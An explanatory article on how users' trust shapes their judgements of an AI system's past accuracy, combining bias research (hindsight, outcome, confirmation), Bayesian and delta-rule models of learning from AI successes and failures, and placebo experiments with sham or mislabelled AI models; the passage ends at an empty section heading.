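# How trust biases retrospective judgements of AI performance and learning about model quality

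## What would a fair judgement of an AI's past performance be?

Suppose a person asks an AI system ten questions about income tax over a week, then goes through the answers with an accountant, who finds six right and four wrong. A colleague asks how good the system is. The person's reply is a retrospective judgement, meaning an assessment of how well the AI has performed so far. This judgement affects whether the person asks the system another question and whether they check the answer.

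The accountant provides ground-truth feedback, which is information from a source independent of the AI and the user about whether each output was correct. A user without an accountant has to rely on perceived accuracy, the share of outputs they believe were correct. The user's trust in the system is one of the things that can make perceived accuracy differ greatly from the true share.

In research on AI, trust is a user's attitude or expectation that a system will perform well. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whatever the user thinks of it. This distinction follows Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of how people come to depend on machines, and it matters because a person can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. An employee may act on the output of a system they doubt because the firm provides no other. Lee and See point out that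 an operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice, and argue that a trust score does not show whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

Calibration is the match between how reliable a user thinks the AI is and how reliable it actually is. If the tax system is right 60% of the time in the long run, a user who expects 80% overtrusts it and one who expects 20% distrusts it. Trust can also be more or less specific. A user may have good reason to expect sound answers on filing deadlines and poor ones on foreign pensions, and a single overall figure would not show this difference.

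A system's results affect how much users trust it, so users who see errors expect more of them. Trust also affects how users judge results, partly because it determines how closely they look. Lee and See describe a closed loop in which operators may monitor a highly trusted system less often, so their trust can keep growing even when the system occasionally fails. They cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in after its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. People seldom use a system they distrust, so they learn little about what it can do. With AI answers, the loop often works through selective checking, which means verifying only some outputs, chosen based on trust or on how the output looks.

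### Hindsight, outcomes and existing beliefs

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it than it was beforehand. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how probable each of four endings had been. Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, reporting an ending raised the probability given to it, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points. Telling people to answer as if they did not know the ending only reduced the shift to 9.2 points. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the paper, with 890 participants,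 and two failed ones.

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe a malpractice suit in which an expert looks at a recent X-ray with an unmistakable tumour and testifies that another physician should have spotted it on an earlier film, which looks fine to the unaided eye. If an AI had read the earlier film, the hospital would mark it down for missing something that may not have been visible. Hindsight bias can also protect a user's existing opinion of an AI. A user who decides after an error that they had always known the AI would get that question wrong feels no surprise and sees nothing to learn. Fischhoff argued that people who underestimate past surprises test their beliefs only weakly. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), his look back at the field, describes underestimating how much one has to learn as a form of overconfidence.

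Outcome bias is rating the same decision or advice as worse because it happened to turn out badly, or better because it turned out well. It differs from hindsight bias, which concerns how probable an event was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to perform a heart operation. The operation would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the decision scored 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had faced the same odds. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said that outcomes ought not to count, but those seven still showed the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*,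 repeated the experiment with 692 people, using separate groups for the good and bad outcomes. They found the effect again, even among participants who said that outcomes should play no part.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes two imaginary patients, Mark and Brian, who are medically identical. A clinical decision system wrongly puts both at very low risk of colon cancer. Mark insists on a colonoscopy, and doctors find and remove polyps. Brian cannot afford one and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake twice, so a user who loses more trust in its accuracy after Brian's case than after Mark's shows outcome bias. Brian's illness is a good reason to be careful about relying on the system where lives are at stake, but it isn't evidence that the system makes mistakes more often than Mark's case suggests.

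Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or remembering evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, stresses that people usually do this without realising it, unlike a lawyer building a case. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental-health professionals and psychology students triage recommendations from a mock AI. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more readily when these matched the diagnosis they had already made. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, found a related pattern in 81 people who chose a diagnosis for a described patient and then heard a scripted AI recommendation. Their confidence rose when the AI agreed and barely changed when it disagreed.

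These two results are easy to overinterpret. When two judges reach the same view independently, their agreement is evidence that both are right, so it is reasonable to give an AI some extra credit for agreeing. In the experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, participants also switched diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials in which the AI contradicted them, compared with 1.2% when it agreed. The flat confidence figure therefore combines people who kept their own view with people who had just adopted the AI's. The harm is clearer when the human and the AI make the same error. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach and colleagues found that AI advice reinforced a pathologist's flawed estimate when it matched that estimate, which they call false confirmation.

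### Learning by counting

All of these biases resemble ordinary learning, in which people also change their minds in response to results. Fischhoff gives a case where hindsight would be sound. A judge who knows of four indistinguishable wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, and then hears of another Gurkha victory may properly raise that outcome's probability above 50%. Baron and Hershey make the same point with cards. Someone who doesn't know the share of red cards in a deck learns about it from each draw, but would learn nothing if they knew the deck was ordinary and replaced each card. Users of an AI mostly don't know how reliable it is, so whether an answer was right is legitimate evidence about the system. It is harder to say how much that evidence should change their opinion.

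Hahn and Harris (2014) argue in *What Does It Mean to be Biased* that measuring a bias requires an optimal model to compare people with, and they use Bayesian belief revision as that model. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, the belief held before considering new evidence, and updates it to a posterior, the belief held afterwards.

Let p be the share of questions that the AI answers correctly in the long run. We can conveniently express a belief about p as a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). This is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose height at p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b). The probability of a given run of s right and f wrong answers is pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the product of these two expressions, pᵃ⁺ˢ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ᶠ⁻¹, which is the curve for Beta(a + s, b + f). Updating the belief therefore means adding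 the number of right answers to a and the number of wrong answers to b. The starting values of a and b act like answers that the user has already seen. Yang and colleagues mention a computational model that uses the same distribution to predict how much users will trust a system from moment to moment, while here we use it as a standard for how much they should trust it.

Two users can both update correctly on the same ten tax answers, 6 right and 4 wrong, and still disagree. Suppose a truster starts at Beta(8, 2), expecting the AI to be right 80% of the time, and a sceptic starts at Beta(2, 8), expecting 20%. After the ten answers, the truster moves to Beta(14, 6), a mean of 70%, and the sceptic to Beta(8, 12), a mean of 40%, which leaves them 30 points apart. If they go on to see a total of 100 answers, 60 of them right, they reach Beta(68, 42) and Beta(62, 48), with means of about 62% and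 56%. When both have seen the same n answers, the gap between their means is 6/(10 + n), which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

How far each answer should move a user's trust depends on their current belief. A single wrong answer lowers the truster from 80% to 73%, while a single right answer raises them only to 82%. The sceptic instead rises about seven points after a right answer and falls about two after a wrong one. A user whose trust falls further after a failure than it rises after a success may therefore be reasoning correctly. Real users do depart from the rule, but that asymmetry alone does not prove it. The order of the answers should make no difference, so four errors followed by six successes should lead to the same posterior as six successes followed by four errors.

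The rule assumes that the AI's accuracy stays constant, that the user knows which answers were right, and that the questions are similarly difficult. Difficulty matters because it affects what Nickerson discusses as the likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a good system would answer 90% of a user's questions correctly and a mediocre one 60%. A correct answer then favours "good" over "mediocre" by 1.5 to 1, and an error favours "mediocre" by 4 to 1. But if a question is so easy that the good system would get it right 99% of the time and the mediocre one 98%, a correct answer is almost no evidence of which system the user has. Nickerson reports that people often check only whether an observation fits the hypothesis they favour, without comparing how probable it would be under the alternative.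 A user who trusts the AI and does this can mistake many easy successes for strong support.

### Where bias enters

People can draw different conclusions from the same evidence without being biased. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* argues more broadly that much of the evidence offered against Bayesian updating comes from study designs whose results are not obviously inconsistent with it.

A stricter standard applies when someone asks how many of the ten answers were right. If the truster and the sceptic can both see the accountant's marks, both should say six, because their priors about the system don't change a tally they already know. If one says eight and the other four, they have misjudged the evidence before using it to update their views of the system.

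A judgement is biased when it departs from the counting rule. This can happen through what users notice, how they interpret or weigh it, or what they remember. The invented cases in the table all have the same true record of six right and four wrong.

| Where bias enters | What the user does | Tally in effect | Resulting belief | Belief under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | The truster overlooks two errors and counts those answers as right | 8 right, 2 wrong | 80% | 70% |
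| Reading | The sceptic marks two vaguely worded but correct answers as wrong | 4 right, 6 wrong | 30% | 40% |
| Weighing | The truster excuses the errors and gives each one half weight | 6 right, 2 wrong | 78% | 70% |
| Remembering | The sceptic later recalls all four errors but only three successes | 3 right, 4 wrong | 29% | 40% |

The truster who overlooks two errors begins and ends with an estimate of 80% accuracy, even though the AI got four of ten answers wrong. The record they saw matched their expectation, so nothing in their experience suggests a problem.

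An observer cannot detect bias from a user's final estimate alone. The truster who excuses errors ends at 78%. A user who starts at Beta(80, 20) and marks all ten new answers accurately also ends at 78%. This user starts with the same expectation of 80%, but bases it on a hundred earlier answers. To tell the two users apart, the observer would need to know how firmly each held their opinion at the start and how they marked each answer.

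## How do an AI's successes and failures change users' trust?

Researchers can separate biased learning from firm prior beliefs by asking users after every answer how much they trust the AI, then comparing each change in trust with the result just before it. In several experiments of this kind, participants learned immediately whether the AI was right. Many real users never get such clear feedback and have to rely on other signs, but these experiments show how people handle evidence once they have it.

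### Do people turn away from an algorithm that errs?

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. They call the resulting preference for human forecasters algorithm aversion. In their experiments, participants chose between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster, and their pay depended on the forecasts of whichever they chose. Participants who had already watched the algorithm make forecasts had less confidence in it, and chose it less often, than those who had not, even if they had watched it outperform the human.

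Other researchers have since used the name "algorithm aversion" for any reluctance to take advice from algorithms, which makes the evidence look more contradictory than it is. In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. That result shows how people respond to the label "algorithm", but not how they react to an algorithm's mistakes. Someone could prefer the algorithm at first and still drop it quickly after a bad forecast.

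Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, tested how people react to a bad forecast. Their 87 participants played the manager of a flood-protection organisation, who had to predict a river's water level in ten rounds and lost money for every centimetre of error. In each round they made a forecast, saw an adviser's forecast and could then revise their own. Everyone got the same advice, but 42 participants believed it came from an algorithm and 45 believed it came from a human expert. The advice was badly wrong in the first round and good in the other nine.

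The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a participant moved as a share of the distance to the adviser's forecast:

weight of advice = |final forecast − first forecast| / |advice − first forecast|

A participant who moves from 200 cm to 220 cm after seeing advice of 240 cm gives the advice a weight of 0.5. After the bad forecast, the weight changed by about the same amount in the algorithm and expert groups. Between the second and tenth rounds, it rose by about 0.3 more for the algorithm than for the expert, a large difference given that the average weight was 0.36. The similar change after the bad forecast is only weak evidence against algorithm aversion, because the sample was small and the standard errors are consistent with the weight falling by about 0.3 more for the algorithm. Participants could also see the adviser's average error over the previous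 34 periods, which gave them a good reason not to overreact to one bad forecast.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw the prediction of an AI that was about 79% accurate and could revise their estimate. Some participants afterwards learned the actual outcome, and some got a chart explaining the AI's predictions. Outcome feedback raised the weight of advice, which measures how far people move their estimates towards the AI's prediction, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The explanations had smaller effects that were not reliable.

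Participants who got feedback relied on the AI more than those who got none, even though the feedback showed them its errors. It also showed them its successes, and on average the AI's estimates were better than their own first estimates. Feedback made reactions more extreme, raising the share of estimates that went past the AI's figure from 8.5% to 21.3% and the share that moved away from it from 3.2% to 6.6%. Participants gave the AI's next prediction less weight when following the AI had made an estimate worse. Feedback made final estimates slightly more accurate in one experiment and had no clear effect on accuracy in the other.

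These results are hard to reconcile with algorithm aversion as a general rule. The tasks differed, since Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose one forecaster, while participants in the dating experiments could adjust their answers by any amount. Expectations may matter too. The same performance may disappoint people who expect an algorithm to be nearly perfect and impress people who expect little.

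### Trust after each answer

Yang and colleagues looked for outcome bias in an experiment with 75 people. Participants studied 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they chose which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial they made a first choice, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. Because there were only two options, they could infer whether the aid had been right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

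| Participant's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Participant's final choice | Mean change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Yang and colleagues found that trust rose after the aid's successes and fell after its failures. Among trials in which participants made the same choices, the falls were 2.6 to 3.1 times as large as the rises. Earlier studies had found this asymmetry when the aid failed only once or twice among many successes. In this study, it persisted when the aid failed as often as 12 times in 40.

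Changes in trust also varied with whether the participant's final answer was right. When the aid wrongly contradicted a correct first choice, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant gave in and by 3.7 if they stuck to their answer, although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. This looks like outcome bias, but participants decided for themselves when to give in, so the two sets of trials may differ in other ways. People probably gave in more often on hard pairs of pictures, where an error is weaker evidence about the aid's quality. That would make trust fall less after giving in, so it cannot explain the result. Resentment at having followed bad advice might explain some of the larger drop. After the aid's successes, the final outcome made no clear difference.

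Trust also depended on how well participants had done alone. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant's first choice had been wrong, compared with 1.2 when it had been right. There was weaker evidence that an error lowered trust more when the participant's first choice had been right. Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect and consider it irrational, but it may be partly rational, because a wrong first choice suggests that the pair was hard, which makes the aid's success better evidence of its quality.

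### Half the Bayesian step

It is hard to say how much a trust rating should change after an AI succeeds or fails, because the rating is not a probability. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, avoided this problem by asking people how likely the AI's next answer was to be right. Their 240 participants did three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant: checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was scripted to be right in 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials. Each task had ten trials, and the order of the tasks varied. In each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated again how likely its next answer was to be right.

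To apply the counting rule, the researchers needed to know how firmly each participant held their opening belief. They asked what the participant would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be correct, and what they would believe if it turned out to be incorrect. Someone who would barely move in either case holds a firm belief. From these replies they worked out n₀, the number of answers that the opening belief is worth, which equals a + b in the Beta(a, b) notation. Under the counting rule, answer number t should then change the belief by

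(outcome − belief) / (n₀ + t)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the belief is the rule's own estimate just before that answer.

If a user starts at 70% with an n₀ of 10 and the assistant gets the first grammar question wrong, the user's belief should fall by 0.70/11, or 6.4 points, to 63.6% under the counting rule. Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but, on average, by only 0.52 times as much as they should have. At that rate, the user's belief would fall by 3.3 points, to 66.7%. After ten questions, three of them answered correctly, the belief would be 50% under the counting rule, but still about 60% if the user made only 0.52 of each adjustment.

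The estimate stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 when Biswas and colleagues changed how they handled inconsistent replies to the hypothetical questions, but it still depends on those questions. If people overstate how strongly they would react to the next answer, n₀ will be too low and the expected updates too large, so people who update normally will appear to update too little.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) later reanalysed their data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of stated beliefs did not change at all after feedback. Those that did change moved by an average of 0.95 of the Bayesian step. Selecting only the reports that moved changes what the slope measures, so the researchers warn against concluding that people ignore most answers and respond almost perfectly to the rest.

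Rounding alone could produce the pattern. Suppose the counting rule calls for a five-point change each time, but a user's belief moves by only 2.5 points and the user reports it to the nearest five. Half of the reports will then show no change and half will show a five-point change, even though the belief moves by the same amount each time.

Some of the unchanged reports look like a failure to learn. Participants whose stated belief never changed in 30 trials received feedback that differed from their beliefs as much as other participants' feedback differed from theirs. On average, their stated beliefs were about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy at both the start and end of a task, while the other participants narrowed their gap from about 30 points to 21.

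Beliefs also carried over between tasks. For every 10 points higher a participant's belief was at the end of one task, it started 3 to 4 points higher in the next. A user who finished one task at 90% would therefore start the next 12 to 17 points above a user who finished at 50%. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rational belief, since the assistant's score on pictures had no bearing on its score in grammar. But participants had no way of knowing this, and because they were using one assistant, they could reasonably suspect that if it did well at one task, it would do well at another. Even so, a user who had just seen the assistant get nine out of ten picture questions right would start the grammar task with raised expectations, although the assistant got seven out of ten grammar questions wrong.

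Participants let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in their own ability. Those who were generally more willing to trust automation also started with a higher estimate of the AI's accuracy, by about 8 points for each additional point on a five-point scale of that willingness.

### Which learning rule fits people best?

The counting rule belongs to a family of rules in which a user compares each result with what they expected and moves their belief by a fraction of the difference. That fraction is the learning rate, written α. If r is the reliability the user believes in and x is the latest result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), then

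new r = old r + α(x − old r)

Under the counting rule, α equals 1/(n₀ + t), so it shrinks as evidence builds up, and each new answer changes the user's trust less. Psychologists call the version with a fixed α the delta rule. Under the delta rule, each answer loses influence as newer ones arrive, and the trust of a user with an α of 0.1 depends mostly on the last ten or twenty answers.

A third possibility is that users have separate learning rates for successes and failures. For example, a user might have a rate of 0.05 after a success and 0.15 after a failure. If the AI is right 90% of the time, this user's belief will settle at around 75%, where many small increases balance a few larger decreases. Unlike the error from slow learning, this error does not go away with more experience.

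*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compared eight models using data from 240 students who had classified ships with an automated aid. Each student classified 120 or 160 ships. After each ship, they saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the aid would be right next time.

A delta rule with two speeds fit best in seven of the eight experimental conditions. In this model, a user keeps a slow and a fast estimate of the aid's reliability, and relies on the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the aid has changed. In one condition, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.38, and the threshold was 0.35. With these values, a user who starts at 80% drops only to 78% after one error. After a second error in a row, the gap between the estimates exceeds the threshold, so the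 user switches to the fast one and drops to 31%. A single success then narrows the gap enough for the user to return to the slow estimate, which is now 76%.

The rules differ most in how they treat the order of evidence. In the table, a user starts at 80% and sees the same six successes and four errors in two orders.

| Learning rule | Four errors, then six successes | Six successes, then four errors |
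| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting, starting from Beta(8, 2) | 70% | 70% |
| Delta rule with α = 0.1 | 75% | 59% |
| Separate rates: 0.05 after successes, 0.15 after failures | 57% | 45% |
| Two speeds, with the average values above | 76% | 15% |

Very few people counted the aid's successes and failures. Strickland and colleagues could clearly match 83% of participants to a single model, and the counting model best fit at most 9% of these in any condition. It best fit only 4% in the condition where the aid's reliability stayed constant, which is where counting works best. However, participants did not know whether reliability would stay constant, and it changed in the other seven conditions, so giving more weight to recent answers was often sensible. People also differed widely. In one condition, a model with no learning best fit 47% of the participants who could be matched to a model.

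The strong reactions to recent answers seem at odds with the half steps that Biswas and colleagues measured. Some of the difference may come from how people reported their beliefs. The students' slider returned to 50% before each estimate, so they had to enter a new figure every time. Strickland and colleagues note that a slider starting at the previous answer may discourage people from reporting small changes. Strickland and colleagues did not test a model with separate rates for successes and failures, so their comparison does not show whether people give failures extra weight.

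### Is it a mistake to react more strongly to failures?

The counting rule moves a trusting user further after a failure than after a success, so trust that is slow to build and quick to lose is not necessarily a sign of bias. Reacting equally to both would mislead the user. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a user's trust rises by one point after each success and falls by one point after each failure. Trust would then rise by an average of six points for every ten answers until it reached the top of the scale. To stay level, it would have to fall four times as much after each failure as it rises after each success.

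This is because failures by a good system are surprising. If a user believes a system is 95% accurate, they expect a success and learn little from it. In information theory, an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. A success by this system therefore carries about 0.07 bits and a failure about 4.3 bits, nearly 60 times as much.

A failure should move the user's belief 19 times as far as a success, not 60 times, because the change depends on the gap between the result and what the user expected. When the user expects a 95% success rate, that gap is 5 points after a success and 95 points after a failure. If the user's belief is Beta(19, 1), a failure lowers the expected success rate from 95% to 90.5%, while a success raises it to 95.2%.

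More generally, if someone learns at the same rate from successes and failures and believes the AI is right with probability m, they will react m/(1 − m) times as strongly to a failure as to a success. In the memory experiment, Yang and colleagues report that trust after the last trial averaged 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, a mean of 71. If we treat this roughly as a 71% chance that the aid is right, equal learning rates would make falls in trust 2.4 times as large as rises. The observed ratios were 2.6 and 3.1, so equal learning rates could explain most of the asymmetry without a bias against failures. The rest could be a real bias, or it could come from treating trust ratings as probabilities and averaging over people who trusted the aid to different degrees.

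The three-task experiment supports the same conclusion. Biswas and colleagues found that participants were much more likely to change their stated beliefs when the result was far from what they had expected. After allowing for that distance, failures were still slightly more likely than successes to change a belief. This is consistent with a small extra reaction to failures, but it could also arise because people near the top of the scale have little room to move up.

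If surprise causes most of the asymmetry, making successes more surprising than failures should reverse it. Li and Steyvers (2026) found such a reversal in *Learning to Trust*. In each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, and an AI then stated which colour was more common and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time for everyone, but it was overconfident for some participants and underconfident for others.

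The researchers described each participant's learning with two quantities, baseline trust b and sensitivity to the AI's confidence w. If the AI states a confidence of c, the participant's belief v that it is right follows from

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w · log(c/(1 − c))

A participant with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI's stated confidence at face value. One with a lower b discounts all of the AI's answers, and one with w = 0 ignores its stated confidence. Both b and w change after each answer, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was and on a learning rate that can differ between right and wrong answers.

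With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after correct answers. A fixed tendency to react more strongly to errors would not produce this reversal. Participants learned most from the results that best revealed what was wrong with the AI's confidence, which were errors made with high confidence by the overconfident AI and correct answers given with low confidence by the underconfident one. The reliability of these rates depends on the model used to estimate them, which matched 75% of individual judgements.

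Most participants learned well. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. In a group whose AI was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident, 44% of participants failed to get above 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in every other group. People can learn to correct for an overconfident or underconfident AI, but many struggle to give up the assumption that higher confidence means higher accuracy.

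Surprise may also explain part of algorithm aversion. If people expect fewer mistakes from an algorithm than from a person, the same mistake should lower their confidence in the algorithm more. This may not apply everywhere, since Leffrang and colleagues found no sign that their participants expected more of the algorithm than of the expert. Surprise also would not justify the choices that Dietvorst and colleagues observed. People should rate an algorithm lower than before if it does worse than they expected, but if they have just watched it beat a human forecaster, they still have more reason to bet on the algorithm.

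## Does trust change how the same performance is judged?

Users who trust an AI more usually rate it as more accurate. This correlation does not show that trust distorts their judgement, since people may trust an AI because it has worked well for them. If a translation system handles French better than Finnish, users who translate French will trust it more and correctly report fewer mistakes. To find out whether trust itself changes a judgement, researchers have to show everyone the same performance and vary only what people expect of it, preferably at random.

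Even then, ratings can differ without bias, because users who follow the counting rule from different starting beliefs will disagree. But the gap between them should shrink to a fifth of its original size after 40 more answers, if each starting belief carries as much weight as ten answers. Ordinary learning cannot easily explain a gap that doesn't shrink, or a disagreement about what happened in those 40 answers.

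### Help from an AI that did not exist

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) held an AI's performance fixed by using no AI. The design comes from medicine, where a placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient. Participants unscrambled letters to make English words. Some believed an AI was adjusting the puzzles' difficulty to help them do well, but nothing was adjusting it.

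In one of two experiments, the researchers recruited 100 people and analysed results from 75. Each person attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it, and the order varied. The researchers said the AI used a webcam to work out people's stress from their heart rate and facial expressions. Participants expected to solve 24.4 of the 40 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24 in both cases (61.2% and 60.8%).

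Participants also rated how well they expected to do in each condition, and afterwards how well they had done, on a seven-point scale. Averaged over both times, the ratings were 4.31 with the AI and 2.93 without it. Averaged over both conditions, they fell from 4.29 before the puzzles to 2.95 after, and the drop was about the same with and without the AI. Kosch and colleagues calculated that the data were five times as likely if the gap between conditions stayed constant as if it changed.

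The counting rule predicts that the gap should narrow rather than stay constant, since participants had 40 puzzles in each condition to learn that the AI made no difference. The rule is only a rough guide here, because people were rating their own performance, not estimating a success rate. The test may also have missed some narrowing, since the standardised difference between conditions was r = 0.64 before the puzzles and 0.45 afterwards.

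The other experiment had mixed results. The researchers recruited 369 people and analysed data from 255 of them, in three groups. People who believed that an AI was responding to their errors expected to do better than the control group, and afterwards said that they had. For people who believed in the webcam system, neither difference was reliable. Each group solved between 68% and 71% of the puzzles.

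Participants could have checked the claim that a run of wrong answers would bring easier puzzles. Even so, both groups with a supposed AI agreed more than the control group that the puzzles had adapted well. The puzzles came in random order, so an easy one sometimes followed an error by chance. Kosch and colleagues suggest that these coincidences impressed people more than the times when no easy puzzle followed, which would be confirmation bias.

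Perhaps the participants were only saying what the researchers seemed to want to hear. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*. They told one group that an AI had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress, and told the other that it had worsened performance, increased stress and was unreliable. They tested 66 people and analysed data from 64. In each trial, a letter appeared for a twentieth of a second, and participants chose which of two similar letters, such as E and F, they had seen. They did 200 trials with the AI supposedly switched on and 200 with it supposedly off.

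Both groups thought they did better with the AI. Their estimates from before and after the task averaged 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI on and 130 with it off. The description they had read made no clear difference, so they were not simply repeating the researchers' claims, although they might still have guessed that the researchers hoped the AI would work. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI.

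Some of the belief faded with experience. On a scale where 50 meant that the AI made no difference to their speed, participants' average rating fell from 62.5 before the task to 54.6 after it. This decline is closer to ordinary learning than the constant gap in the puzzle experiment was.

Believing in the AI may also have improved participants' performance slightly. With the AI supposedly on, they responded in 604 milliseconds on average instead of 611, and got 90.07% of the letters right instead of 89.35%. The gain in accuracy is about 1.4 letters in 200, whereas participants credited the AI with about 13. Programmers have similarly overestimated how much time AI tools save them.

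Kloft and colleagues repeated the first part of the experiment online with 90 people, using only the discouraging description and measuring only expectations. Participants who had to show they understood the description no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster. Some laboratory participants may therefore have ignored the warning because they had not understood it.

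In a later experiment, a sham AI raised expectations but had no clear effect on the ratings that followed. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. They believed the mouse had no AI in one round, predictive AI in another and AI with a biosensor in a third. Their expectations averaged 3.61, 5.57 and 5.64 respectively on a seven-point scale. The three conditions did not differ reliably in how usable the students found the mouse, how hard they felt they had worked, or how quickly and accurately they clicked.

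This conflicts with the puzzle experiments less than it seems to. Kosch and colleagues also found no effect on how hard people felt they had worked. Their effect appeared when they asked people to compare conditions, which von Felten and colleagues did only before the task. In interviews, many of the students described the mouse with predictive AI as smoother or faster. The mouse experiment also had only 28 participants, so it could have missed a small effect. Mouse users may also have little room to imagine a benefit, because they see at once whether they have hit the target.

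### Real models under the wrong name

In the sham experiments, people judged their own performance with an AI, which is not quite the same as judging an AI's answers. The Kloft team thinks the problem extends to real products. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports their concern that a placebo effect may exaggerate or hide small differences between versions of a language model.

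*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this question with working models. Each of the 162 participants used one of six models, three of OpenAI's GPT models and three of Anthropic's Claude models, to produce an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, they saw a page that named a model and scored its abilities. The page was accurate for a third of participants, described a stronger model than the one they would use for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. A person using GPT-3.5 might believe they had GPT-5.

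Before using the model, people who had read a description of a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who had read a description of a weaker one rated it at 4.79. After the three tasks, the first group had lowered its ratings and the second had raised them, but some of the gap remained. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and the description had no clear effect on it.

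The remaining gap is more impressive than its size suggests. The researchers could oversell only the weaker models in each family and undersell only the stronger ones, so people with inflated expectations used worse models on average. If ratings depended only on performance, we would expect these people to give lower ratings.

Morabito and colleagues also found that the quality of a participant's work did not predict how their impression of the model changed. However, GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human raters, so a real link would be hard to detect. Impressions improved when people said that the model had met or exceeded their expectations, and when they had become more confident in their ability to do the tasks with it. It is unsurprising that people come to think better of a model they say exceeded their expectations.

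The model's description also affected how people worked. On the acronym task, people who thought they had a stronger model sent more, shorter messages, and their final acronyms were closer to the model's own wording. People who thought they had a weaker model wrote longer messages and contributed more themselves. Two users can therefore see different evidence from the same model by asking it for different things.

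### When the evidence is unclear

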